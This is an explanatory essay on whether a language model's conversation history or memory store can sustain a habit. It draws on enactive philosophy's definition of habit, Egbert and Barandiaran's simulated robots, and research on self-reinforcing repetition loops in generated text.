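# Can a language model's conversation history or stored memory sustain a habit?

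## How a model with fixed weights carries its past

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. An agent is a model connected to tools, so that some of its text triggers actions, such as opening a file or sending an email. Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer complaints. A customer writes about a cracked lamp. The agent offers a replacement rather than a refund, and saves a note to a file saying to offer a replacement first for damaged goods. A week later, in a new session, another customer writes about a cracked vase. The agent opens the file, reads the note and offers a replacement.

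This looks like a habit. In the enactive approach in the philosophy of mind, a habit is a pattern of behaviour that sustains the conditions for its own recurrence, and the note could be such a condition. But the agent might have offered the second customer a replacement without the note, because training had given it that tendency. To tell these cases apart, we need to know where a model's past behaviour can leave a mark and how that mark can affect the model later. A *trace* is a lasting mark that behaviour leaves and that can influence later behaviour. A *medium* is whatever holds traces and lets them have that influence, as grass does for a footpath.

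### One token at a time

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software around the model picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities, then adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 such rounds, and from the second round on, the model's input includes its own output.

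A conversation works the same way. Chat software turns the entire history into one flat prompt, a single sequence of the user's messages and the model's earlier replies (*Curved Inference*, 2025). Markers in the text show whose turn each passage was. The model has no other record of having written anything, so whatever text is marked as its own functions as its past. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced the earlier replies in some conversations with unrelated filler. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 apologised for its "unrelated garbage text", though it had written none of the filler.

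### Attention, and why the cache is not a second memory

The step that lets earlier tokens affect the next one is attention. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and revises it layer by layer. At each layer it multiplies the token's vector by weight matrices to get three more vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. For the token at position *p*, it compares the query with the key of every position *j* up to *p* and turns the results into shares that add up to one:

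αₚⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qₚ · kⱼ / √d)

Here *d* is the number of entries in each key vector. The layer then multiplies each value by its share, adds up the results, Σⱼ αₚⱼvⱼ, and uses the sum to update the token's vector. A sentence the model wrote thousands of tokens ago can therefore still affect the next token if its keys match the current query well enough.

Computing all the keys and values afresh for each new token would be wasteful. Those of earlier tokens do not depend on later ones, as *Lexico* (2024), a paper on compressing them, points out, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. The cache looks like a memory inside the model, separate from the text. But its contents follow entirely from the text and the weights. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, had six models generate 30 tokens with the cache, then removed it and recomputed everything.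 Under greedy decoding the tokens were identical in all six. These were small models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, though the reasoning rests on the architecture and not on size. (Some models have layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. Rebuilding the keys there also takes each token's position in that window, which is bookkeeping about the text and nothing more.)

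A trace in a conversation is a piece of text. If someone deletes that text and recomputes the cache, the model keeps nothing of it. But any later text that the model wrote under its influence remains in the conversation, and an experimenter who wants the trace gone has to deal with that too.

### What enters the context window and what leaves it

The context window is the text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account when it produces the next token. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* lists what a Claude model's window contains: the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), tool definitions, every message, every tool result, and the model's own output, which becomes input for the next turn. The newest Claude models have windows of a million tokens, and other Claude models have windows of 200,000. The output includes any reasoning the model writes before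 it answers. On recent Claude models this reasoning stays in the window in later turns by default, while on older ones the software removes it. Two versions of one product may therefore differ in how much of their past behaviour stays in the window, apart from any difference in weights.

Text leaves the window in several ways. Some chat interfaces truncate the conversation, dropping the oldest messages first. Software can also have a model summarise the older part of the conversation, then replace that part with the summary. In *Context engineering*, a tutorial from Anthropic, Isabella He (2026) ran a research agent over eight long documents with summarisation set to start at 180,000 tokens. A summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced everything before it. The summary contained all three of the central facts she looked for, but none of the three details from appendix tables. The check was crude,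 since it searched for strings such as "18" and "60" in a single run, but the result is what one would expect. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey by Du (2026), uses the term "summarisation drift" for the loss that builds up over repeated summaries. Du gives the example of a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly, which may survive one summary but be lost by the third.

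A lighter method replaces only old tool results with a placeholder and keeps the record of the agent's calls. Traces of the agent's behaviour therefore remain in the context after the results are gone.

Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Information can reach the next session only if it is stored outside the context window.

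### The memory store

A memory store is a set of files or a database outside the model, to which an agent writes and from which selected items go back into its context. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents one such store, a directory of files that the agent can create, edit and delete. With that tool, the case of the lamp and the vase would run as follows:

1. *Act.* The agent offers the lamp's owner a replacement.
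2. *Write.* It produces a command to create a file with the note in it, and the shop's software carries the command out. An instruction to record progress comes with the tool, which adds it to the system prompt automatically.
3. *Select.* A week later the window is empty again. The same instruction has the agent view its memory directory before doing anything else. It gets back a list of file names and opens those that bear on the task.
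4. *Insert.* The text of the file arrives as a tool result and so becomes part of the context.
5. *Act.* The agent writes its next reply from a context that now contains the note.

Du puts the cycle into two equations, where *t* counts the agent's steps:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The action *a* depends on the current input *x*, the goals *g*, and what the reading step *R* takes from the memory *M*. The updating step *U* then builds the next state of the memory from the previous state, the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward *r*. Because memory and action affect each other, Du warns that one bad entry can spoil many later steps.

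A stored note can affect the model only if it is loaded into the context. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the whole store from what the agent retrieves at a given moment. Anthropic states that Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's own notes, whichever comes first, so a note further down is not loaded with them. Other systems search for records that resemble the current input, and some favour records that the agent has used before.

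In a tutorial by He, an agent read four documents and saved about 3,000 tokens of notes. It then got a follow-up task covering those four documents and four new ones, once with its notes and once with an empty directory. It read only the new documents when it had the notes, but all eight when it didn't. This is hardly surprising, since the task had told the agent to rely on its notes where it could. But the notes made the agent less likely to repeat its earlier reading, which shows that a stored trace can influence later behaviour without sustaining the behaviour that produced it.

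### Three places for a mark

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in three layers: the weights, the context, and the software around the model, where it places memory. The traces that past behaviour leaves in these layers differ mainly in how they get there and how long they last.

| Place | How behaviour leaves a mark there | How long the mark lasts |
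|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only through further training | Until the next training |
| Context window | Every token the model produces joins it | Until truncation, a summary or the end of the session |
| Memory store | The agent writes a record | Until something deletes or overwrites the record |

A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so what it did yesterday has no effect on them. Its past behaviour can still affect the weights of a later model if a developer trains that model on logs of its conversations.

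### Trace or disposition

A disposition is a tendency fixed in the weights, present whatever the current context or memory holds. The shop's agent may have a disposition to offer replacements. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it offers one in 95 of 100 such complaints when its directory is empty, and in 97 when the directory contains the note. The note then has almost no effect, and the disposition explains both of the replacements made a week apart. If the figures are 50 and 97, the first replacement had an even chance of being offered, and the note made the second nearly certain. Someone who only watched the agent would see a replacement, a note, and another replacement in both cases.

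An agent may also repeat a behaviour because its situation stays the same. If the shop's system prompt discourages refunds, that prompt appears in every session and influences the agent the same way each time. Although the prompt is in the context, the agent did not write it, so it is not a trace of the agent's behaviour. Any test for a habit has to hold the prompt constant.

A behaviour can sustain itself through its traces only if the behaviour and the traces depend on each other. An experiment can test this by removing the traces to see whether the behaviour continues, and by preventing the behaviour to see whether the traces still appear.

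### Removing the trace

In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took conversations in which a simulated user reveals a task piece by piece and replaced every model reply before the final answer with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user messages unchanged and had the same model write the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) became failures.

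About half the failures, then, disappeared when the model's own earlier text was removed. Some would probably have disappeared on a plain rerun, because conversations selected for failing tend to do better the next time by chance. Li and colleagues ran 60 selected edits of single replies three times each with random sampling turned off, and 17 did not give the same kind of result every time. The average over all 2,973 conversations avoids this selection problem, and it rose only from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect of removing the earlier replies varied widely by task and model. Tasks that require function calls gained .223, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost .149.

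Shorter histories do not explain the effect. In 264 conversations, Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply, and the gain was .068, compared with .069 for the single word. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, they then replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it. On average, 57.6% of the original replies in a conversation made no difference to the final score, 31.5% lowered it and 10.8% raised it.

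These figures measure success and failure rather than whether a particular behaviour recurs. Huang and colleagues looked for recurring behaviour directly. In one example, a user asks for a plot using one statistical method and then for another using a different method, and the model carries a setting from its first program into the second, where it is a bug. A second model, used as a judge, flagged 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 for wrongly carrying something over from earlier replies. For the 96 cases in the three most common categories, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with filler of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge flagged none of the new answers.

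That zero calls for some caution, because material can hardly carry over once its source is gone. The earlier replies in these conversations also came from logs of real chats, so GPT-5.2 was mostly continuing another model's errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that text in the transcript can keep an error going, but weaker evidence that a model keeps its own errors going.

Both teams also held the user's messages fixed. A real user who had received different replies might have written something else, so the model's past behaviour could also affect its future behaviour by changing what the user writes.

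### Preventing the behaviour

The other intervention stops the behaviour but leaves the traces in place. For a month, the shop could remove the agent's ability to send replacements while keeping every existing note, then check how much of the habit remains. The block should add as little text as possible to the transcript, since an error message there would be a new trace.

If the note is still in its file after a month, and replacements resume at the old rate on the day the block ends, the note supports the behaviour but, like a printed sign, doesn't need the behaviour in order to last. If the notes have lapsed because nothing renewed them, and either choice is again equally likely, the notes and the behaviour depend on each other. Which of these happens depends a good deal on the medium. In a context window that drops its oldest text, each new message brings the traces of a blocked behaviour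 closer to being dropped. In a memory store they remain unless something removes them, and whether that happens depends on the agent and on whoever built the store.

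## What the enactive approach means by a habit

When the shop's notes and its replacements depend on each other, they form the kind of loop that enactive philosophers consider central to a habit. These philosophers also require more than a loop, because many processes depend on their own results and few of them are habits.

The enactive approach is a school of thought in philosophy of mind and cognitive science that Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch launched in 1991. They rejected the idea that a mind works by computing over internal representations of the world, and held that thinking grows out of recurring patterns of sensing and moving as a living creature acts in its surroundings. They drew on the example of the living cell, which Varela and Humberto Maturana had described in the 1970s as a network of chemical reactions that makes the components those reactions depend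 on. Varela and Maturana called this property autopoiesis, or self-production. The cell's molecules are replaced over time, but its organisation persists, and only while the cell is active. Later enactive writers asked whether behaviour could have the same form. Nail-biting, for example, does nothing for survival, but it may persist because each bout helps bring about the next.

### Two definitions

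In his doctoral thesis, *Mental life. A naturalized approach to the autonomy of cognitive agents*, Barandiaran Fernandez (2008) defined a habit as "a self-sustaining pattern of sensorimotor coordination". Sensorimotor coordination is the fit between what a creature senses and how it moves, where each keeps changing the other. On his definition, such a pattern forms when the stability of a particular way of acting becomes coupled with the stability of the mechanisms that generate it.

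Someone reaches into the left coat pocket for the house keys every evening. This way of acting is stable, and so are the mechanisms behind it, which include connections in the nervous system, a practised movement, and the keys being in the left pocket, where the person put them back that morning. Each reach strengthens the connections, and finding the keys there gives the person a reason to put them back in the same place. The connections and the location of the keys then make the next reach go to the left as well. Neither kind of stability comes first, and if one were lost, the other would gradually be lost too.

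*The Enactive Approach to Habits* (Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese, 2019), a review of this literature, defines a habit as an adaptive, precarious and self-sustaining network of processes in the nervous system, in the body, and between the body and its surroundings. This network generates the patterns of sensing and moving that an observer sees. The review therefore identifies the habit with everything that produces a pattern of behaviour, whereas the thesis identifies it with the pattern itself. The review also adds two important conditions to the thesis's definition by requiring the network to be adaptive and precarious.

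### Four criteria

Between them the two definitions give four criteria that a candidate has to meet.

*Circular dependence* means that a behaviour and the conditions that produce it maintain each other. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese derive this from a more general notion, operational closure. In an operationally closed system, each process affects at least one other process in the system and depends on at least one other. Woolford and Egbert describe a habit as "continually reproducing the conditions of its own performance". It isn't enough for a behaviour to affect later behaviour. The notes kept by He's research agent saved it from reading the same documents again, so they affected its later behaviour, but they made the earlier behaviour less likely.

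*Precariousness* means that the pattern would decay if the activity that renews it stopped. Ezequiel Di Paolo, whose account Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese follow, requires that the separate processes depend on the network they sustain and would die out if left on their own. A path across a lawn is precarious in this way, since the grass grows back when people stop walking there. A wheel rut in a stone road is not. Carts deepen the rut and the rut guides the carts, so there is circular influence, but the rut would still be there long after the last cart. (In the end rain wears away stone as well. The definitions give no time limit, and the sensible reading is that the decay has to be fast enough for the behaviour's renewal to make a difference.)

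*Adaptivity* is the capacity to change one's activity to compensate for threats to one's continuation. Di Paolo introduced the term for organisms, which regulate themselves with respect to the limits beyond which they would die. When applied to a habit, it concerns the continuation of the habit itself, whether or not that benefits the person who has it. When an office bans smoking and a smoker starts going down to the doorway every hour, the habit has survived a change in its surroundings by taking a new form, though this is bad for the smoker. Adaptivity requires more than stability, since a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a nudge is stable but does not regulate anything.

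*Realisation in sensorimotor coordination* means that the pattern is a loop through the world, in which movement changes what the creature senses and what it senses shapes its next movement. Arithmetic that a computer repeats without affecting its own inputs would not count, however regular. Both definitions include this requirement, which reflects the enactive approach's view of where minds come from.

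Barandiaran's 2008 definition of a habit includes circular dependence and sensorimotor coordination. It also implies precariousness, because a pattern that would last anyway does not need to sustain itself. It does not mention adaptivity, which Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese require in their 2019 definition, so a pattern can be a habit under the first definition but not the second.

### Ideas that are easy to confuse with it

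The idea that repetition breeds repetition is much older than the enactive approach. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, suggest that its first scientific statement may be the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of exercise. This law says that the connection between a situation and a response grows stronger the more often the two have gone together, and the more vigorous and prolonged those connections were. It gives half of the circle, in which doing something makes it likelier next time, but it takes the situation as given. An experimenter puts a cat in a box, and the cat's response plays no part in its being put there again. This formulation also describes only how the connection strengthens, not how it fades when the animal stops responding.

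The concept of habit that most psychologists now use grew from these beginnings. As Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese summarise it, a habit is a rigid pattern of behaviour that someone has often repeated in a stable context, so that cues in the context trigger it automatically, with little awareness or deliberation. Neuroscientists add that behaviour is habitual if it does not respond to the value of its outcome, and goal-directed if it does. Egbert and Barandiaran give the example of a rat that is short of salt and has learned routes to several sources of water. It takes the route it knows best instead of the one to the saltiest water. Researchers long thought that separate brain systems produced the two kinds of behaviour, but Egbert and Barandiaran cite newer work suggesting that these systems are more closely integrated.

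The enactive approach defines a habit by what keeps the behaviour in existence. It does not require the behaviour to be triggered automatically or to be indifferent to outcomes. Suppose someone reaches for a pocket at the ringtone of a phone they gave up ten years ago, and the response has kept its full strength all that time without practice. This would be a perfect stimulus-response habit but not an enactive one, because it would not be precarious. An enactive habit may also be quite flexible. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese count driving and playing the piano as habits, and both take more than a fixed response to a cue.

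Positive feedback alone is also not enough for a habit. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the amplified sound and feeds it back to be amplified again, until a small noise becomes a howl. The howl sustains the conditions it depends on and stops as soon as somebody mutes the microphone, so it arguably meets the criteria of circular dependence and precariousness. But it doesn't compensate when the microphone moves away, and it doesn't coordinate sensing with movement. The stone rut also involves positive feedback, but it isn't precarious. A rising curve in which repetition leads to more repetition is therefore evidence of feedback, but not evidence that the other criteria for a habit are met.

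Recent work on language models uses the word in another way. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents do everyday tasks that can reasonably be done in several ways. Asked how to limit a child's use of a tablet, for example, Claude asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several devices. The researchers described such differences on 23 behavioural axes, had 18 models do 86 tasks three times each, and used a further model to label the 4,644 runs. The resulting profiles were stable. When the researchers compared a model's profile from half of the tasks with all the models' profiles from the other half, the closest match was the same model 89.9% of the time.

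The profiles are also hard to change. When Song and colleagues instructed Google's Gemma 4 31B to adopt its rarest behaviour on each axis, the average frequency of those behaviours rose only from 3.6% to 23.0%. They then trained the smaller Gemma 4 12B on runs by Claude Opus 5. The similarity between the two models' profiles barely changed, going from about 0.604 to 0.601 or 0.607 depending on the training method, on a scale where 1 means identical.

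All of this concerns dispositions. The agents could search the web, run Python, question the user and submit an answer, but they had no memory store, so nothing carried over from one run to the next. A model's profile would be the same after a month without use. The profile is therefore a habit in the everyday sense of a characteristic way of doing things, but it is nearly the opposite of a habit in the enactive sense, because its stability does not depend on its being performed.

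### Grass paths for a robot

Egbert and Barandiaran built a simulation to show that the definition could describe a working mechanism. They started with an analogy to paths in grass. The more people use a path, the less grass grows on it, and the less grass there is, the more people choose the path. They called the counterpart of the grass in a robot's behaviour an *iterant deformable sensorimotor medium*.

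A sensorimotor space is the set of all possible combinations of a robot's sensor and motor states. A robot with one light sensor and one motor has a two-dimensional space, and at any moment it is at one point in that space. The paths in this model are sequences of such points, not routes across a floor. A sensorimotor medium is a rule that determines what the motors do next at each point. The medium is deformable if the rule changes with the states the robot passes through, and iterant if the change makes the robot more likely to follow similar paths again.

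The medium consists of nodes. A node is a record of one moment, with three parts:

- a position *p*, the state of all sensors and motors at that moment, with each scaled to lie between 0 and 1;
- a velocity *v*, the rate at which each sensor and motor was changing;
- a weight *w*, which starts at 0 and changes from then on.

Two quantities decide how strongly a node affects the robot. One depends on the node's weight:

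ω(w) = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.0025 w))

The other is the nearness of the node to the robot's current state *x*:

d(p, x) = 2 / (1 + exp(1000 · ‖p − x‖²))

where ‖p − x‖ is the distance between the two points. Nearness is 1 when the robot is exactly in the recorded state, and it drops off steeply. At a distance of 0.03 it is about 0.58, and at 0.1 it is below 0.0001. A node therefore matters only when the robot is in almost the same situation again.

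The controller then sets the rate of change of the motors, μ, to an average over all nodes:

dμ/dt = (1/φ(x)) · Σ ω(w) · d(p, x) · [v + Γ(p − x, v)], taking only the motor parts of the bracket

The first term in the bracket makes the motors change as they did when the robot was last in this state. The term Γ pulls the robot towards the node, and so back to familiar states when it has strayed. Γ excludes any pull along *v*, so the attraction cannot cancel the recorded movement. *Corrigendum* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2015) fixed a misprint in the formula for Γ and confirmed that the simulations had used the right one. Dividing by φ(x), the sum of ω·d over all nodes, turns the total into an average. The controller commands only the motors. What the sensors register next depends on the robot's body and on where the light is.

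A node has no effect for its first 10 time units, because otherwise the newest nodes would outweigh the older ones and the robot would keep doing whatever it was already doing. The robot adds a new node only where φ is below 1, meaning that the existing nodes there are sparse or faint. A well-used path therefore gets new nodes as its old ones fade, so the path can outlast any single node.

### Decay and renewal in numbers

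The weight of a node obeys one short equation:

dw/dt = −1 + 10 d(p, x)

The −1 term weakens the record of a state at a constant rate, as grass grows back over a path. The other term strengthens the record, as walking keeps the path clear, but only while the robot is near that state.

A new node has weight 0, which gives it an influence ω of 1. If the robot never comes near the node's state again, *d* stays at practically 0 and the node loses one unit of weight per time unit. After 1,000 time units its weight is −1,000 and its influence is 2/(1 + e^2.5) = 2/13.18, or about 0.15. After 2,000 time units its influence is about 0.013. With enough visits the influence rises instead, but never above 2.

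For a node's weight to stay constant over time, the two terms must balance on average, so *d* must average 0.1. While the robot is exactly in the recorded state, the node gains nine units of weight per time unit, so one time unit there makes up for nine spent far away. The weight would also stay constant if the robot remained at a distance of about 0.054 from that state. A pattern that recurs too seldom will therefore fade, however many times the robot has performed it.

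The −1 in the equation distinguishes a habit from mere feedback. Without it, repetition would still strengthen the nodes and the nodes would still cause repetition, but no node would ever weaken, so the behaviour would no longer have to recur in order to last.

### What the robots did

In the first experiment, a robot moved along a line with a light at the origin. It had one motor and one light sensor, whose reading was 1/(1 + x²) at distance *x*. For 20 time units, Egbert and Barandiaran drove the motor with m = cos(t/2)/2, so that the robot moved back and forth on one side of the light. Then they let the medium control the motor, and the robot kept oscillating with about the same range, rhythm and distance from the light. At time 35 they moved it back to its starting place, which put it in an unfamiliar sensorimotor state, and it quickly returned to the trained oscillation.

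The experiment demonstrates that the nodes can reproduce a behaviour and correct deviations from it. The correction is the nearest thing in the model to adaptivity, but it is a weak form, closer to the marble in the bowl than to the smoker in the doorway. The return to the oscillation is not yet evidence that the behaviour sustains itself, because the nodes had hardly begun to fade. By time 35, even a node created at the start and never revisited would still have an influence of 0.96, so a medium that never faded would have done about as well.

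The medium cannot learn some behaviours. Suppose a trainer made the robot swing widely for ten seconds and then narrowly for ten. The switch would depend only on elapsed time, but the nodes record only the states of the robot's sensors and motors. To learn this pattern, the robot would need an extra sensor for the passage of time.

In the second experiment, the robot had two wheels and two directional light sensors, and it moved in a square arena with a light in the middle. A simple controller trained the robot by steering it for 100 time units. In one version, each wheel slowed down as the sensor on its side detected more light. When the light was on the left, the left wheel slowed, so the robot turned towards the light and stopped close to it. A second version added a side-to-side wiggle to the approach. In a third, each sensor slowed the opposite wheel, so the robot turned away from the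 light. Every 50 time units, during training and afterwards, the simulation moved the robot to a random place and gave its motors random values.

When the medium took over, robots trained to seek the light still tended to approach it, the robot trained to avoid it kept away, and the robot trained with the wiggle still wiggled. These behaviours lasted longer than the nodes from training could have remained effective without renewal. Egbert and Barandiaran call this the first clear case of a habit in the model. The behaviour led the robot back through the states where its nodes lay, which strengthened them. They infer this from the equations. A run with the renewal term switched off would have tested it more directly, because the trained behaviour should then fade, but the paper has no such run.

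In the third experiment, nobody trained the robot. Egbert and Barandiaran filled the medium with 5,000 nodes generated from 100 random walks through the four-dimensional sensorimotor space. They then repeatedly started the robot from random positions with random motor values, ran it for 100 time units, and analysed the last 25. Its trajectories fell into five groups. In one, it circled the light in a square with rounded corners. In every group, the robot stayed within a certain range of distances from the light, so random nodes did not simply produce random behaviour. Some robots with other random nodes had habits that kept them far from the light, and others had habits of both kinds.

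The patterns were sorted into five groups by eye, and a different observer might have found four or six. But the experiment shows, as training could not, that patterns can form without anyone putting them in. Of the many possible movements, the ones that lasted were those that led to their own repetition.

Some habits in the model did not last, so not every habit was an attractor, a state or region towards which a process tends from many different starting points. Egbert and Barandiaran observed a robot that turned in a tight loop but got slightly closer to the light on each round, until it entered a region where other nodes took over. A pattern can repeat for a while, with each repetition moving the robot further from the conditions the pattern needs.

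### Robots that see and robots that hear

*Modeling habits* did not settle how much the form of a habit depends on the body that has it. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) examines this question with a revised version of the medium. A source of light and sound now moved around the arena in a circle, pausing once per lap. "Visual" robots had two sensors that responded to how close the source was and whether they faced it. "Auditory" robots had two that responded to how fast the source was approaching or receding, as the pitch of a passing siren does. The robots otherwise differed only in where their sensors were placed.

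The revision changed how a node's influence decays. In the older model, the influence shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the new one, a node has no influence once its weight falls to zero or below, and the motors change at random where there are too few active nodes. The robots therefore moved randomly at first, and some of these movements settled into patterns.

One visual robot developed several habits, following the source in some and avoiding it in others. It established one pattern around time 250, dropped it, and returned to it around time 1,250, when a few repetitions renewed the nodes enough for them to survive until near the end of the run. So a habit in this model can lapse for a long time and return, provided the robot resumes it before its nodes have gone. This robot was a favourable case, because the researchers simulated ten robots of each kind and picked one of each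 that showed a wide variety of habits and returned to some of them. Some of the other robots quickly settled into a single pattern and stayed there.

The paper also gives the argument for circular dependence in its simplest form. A node lasts only if the robot keeps returning to the state that the node records. Where the robot goes depends on the nodes, directly through the motors and indirectly through how the motors' movements affect the sensors. So the nodes make possible the behaviour they need in order to last. The argument is sound for the model because the researchers wrote both premises into it as rules. For a language model with a memory store, someone would have to establish the corresponding premises by experiment.

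To compare the senses, the researchers ran 50 visual and 50 auditory robots and measured how much time the motors spent in each state. The distributions were more alike within each group than between the groups (p = 0.011 for the motor states). So the way a robot sensed the source affected how it moved, although no part of the controller contained a description of either sense. This result supports the fourth criterion more than the others. It suggests that habits in this medium are part of a loop through the body and its surroundings, but a medium whose nodes never faded might well have produced a similar difference.

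### Why the habit is not in the nodes

Egbert and Barandiaran argue that the robot's habit includes the repeated performance of the behaviour, and that the nodes are only one part of a system that extends through the robot's body and its environment. They reject the idea that the habit is stored in the nodes, as one might say that the agent's habit is stored in its notes. If something in the environment prevents the robot from performing the pattern, nothing renews the nodes, the nodes no longer bring about the behaviour, and the whole system ceases to exist. They compare it with the rolling cells that form in a pan of liquid heated from below, which disappear when the heating stops.

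*Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* adds that the nodes do not represent the habit. No other part of the robot reads them, and they can be used only to perform the behaviour. By contrast, the shop agent's note is a sentence in English. The shop's owner can read it, copy it into a training manual or give it to another agent without anyone sending a replacement.

How quickly a prevented habit ends in the 2014 model is less simple than the comparison with heated liquid suggests, because the division by φ makes a node's effect depend on its influence relative to its neighbours. If something keeps the robot out of one region of its sensorimotor space for 1,000 time units, and every node there starts with weight 0, each node fades to an influence of 0.15. That factor appears in both the sum and the φ that divides it, so it cancels, and the faded nodes steer the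 robot just as they did before when it returns. The old behaviour weakens only if some other behaviour has meanwhile added or strengthened nodes in the same region. This fits Egbert and Barandiaran's remark that, without renewal, new or reinforced nodes would override the trained behaviour.

Under the 2022 rules, a habit can't survive this way, because a node that has decayed to zero drops out entirely and the motors go back to moving at random. The claim that a habit ends when something prevents its performance is therefore strictly true of the 2022 model, but it is true of the earlier model only where there is competition.

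A memory store would behave like the earlier model if it always returned the note that best matched the complaint, regardless of the note's age. A two-year-old note about a cracked lamp would have its full effect on the day the block ends, unless the agent had since written a note that matched better.

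## Repetition loops in generated text

A language model can keep repeating itself within a single reply, with no memory store involved. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a model the opening of an encyclopaedia passage about a crater on the Moon and let it continue by greedy decoding. After a sentence about the crater's age, the model wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands," then repeated that sentence over and over. In the human-written encyclopaedia text that the model had learned from, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

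In a repetition loop, each repeated sentence is both the behaviour and a record of it. The sentence stays in the context window, where it may make the next copy more likely. But the model might have written the sentence again even without the earlier copies in its context.

### The self-reinforcement effect

Xu and colleagues tested this without letting the model write anything. They pasted a sentence into the context up to 100 times and read off the probability that the model gave to each token of the next copy. Their main measure is the average over the *L* tokens of the sentence:

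TPₙ = (1/L) Σₗ p(xₗ | n copies of the sentence, x₁, …, xₗ₋₁)

They did this with 1,000 sentences from the encyclopaedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. In all three sets, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. This rise in the probability of a passage as its copies accumulate is called the *self-reinforcement effect*.

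Sentences that were probable to begin with gained probability faster than the random strings did, and came close to their ceiling after only a few copies. This helps explain why greedy decoding is so prone to loops. It always takes the most probable token, so it tends to write sentences with a high initial probability, which are the ones that repetition strengthens most.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the effect in larger models too. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A", the probability that LLaMA-7B gave to the final "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. The probability also came close to 1 for repeated strings of random tokens. They suggest that the earlier result for random strings was weaker because the model was smaller and trained on much less text.

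Reinforcement doesn't need exact copies. It also occurred when most of each copy was replaced with fresh random tokens, so that only a few tokens recurred. One recurring token was enough to produce some reinforcement. When two neighbouring tokens recurred, their probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated the two, it rose to about 0.2, however far apart they were.

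The tendency to copy probably comes from training. Yan and colleagues found that in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. A model trained to predict such text would learn the same pattern. The model therefore has this tendency before a loop begins, and only the number of copies in the context changes from one cycle to the next.

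In both experiments the researchers supplied the repeated text. *Penalty Decoding* (Zhu, Hao and Wang, 2023) instead let GPT2-XL write freely and compared the probability of each recurring sequence with its probability at the previous occurrence. Under greedy decoding, 37.8% of all four-token sequences were repeats that had become more probable, compared with 1.7% under a common form of random sampling. This percentage rises with both the amount of repetition and the strength of reinforcement, so it cannot separate the two. It does show that the effect occurs in text a model wrote itself.

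### Heads and neurons that copy

A transformer layer runs several attention calculations, called attention heads, in parallel. Some of them, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. When the crater model writes "southern" for the second time, an induction head attends to the "edge" that followed the first "southern" and makes "edge" more likely to come next. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) notes that researchers usually attribute the self-reinforcement effect to these heads.

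Individual neurons also contribute to repetition loops. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four small models and compared every neuron's activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its activity over the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity kept rising as the repetition continued. Switching these neurons off where a loop began reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings.

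Raising the activity of the same neurons caused loops in ordinary text. In one example, the model finished the sentence it was writing and then started copying text from before the intervention. But raising the activity of randomly chosen neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so disrupting a model may cause loops for reasons that have little to do with copying.

Two loops with identical text can also have different causes. In *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025), Mahaut and Franzon gave the model Pythia-1.4B the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences. Under greedy decoding, 82% of the model's continuations ended in a loop. The researchers then pasted each looping passage twice into an otherwise empty context, which made the model produce the same loop.

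After the human-written openings, the model gave the looping text a high probability from the first cycle, but after the pasted copies, the probability started low and rose sharply at about the second cycle. Two attention heads supported the loop in both settings, though after a human-written opening they peaked only once the context held two copies. A third head supported only the loops that arose naturally, and a fourth only the pasted ones. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop may begin by one mechanism and then trigger copying once enough copies have accumulated.

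### Loops in reasoning models

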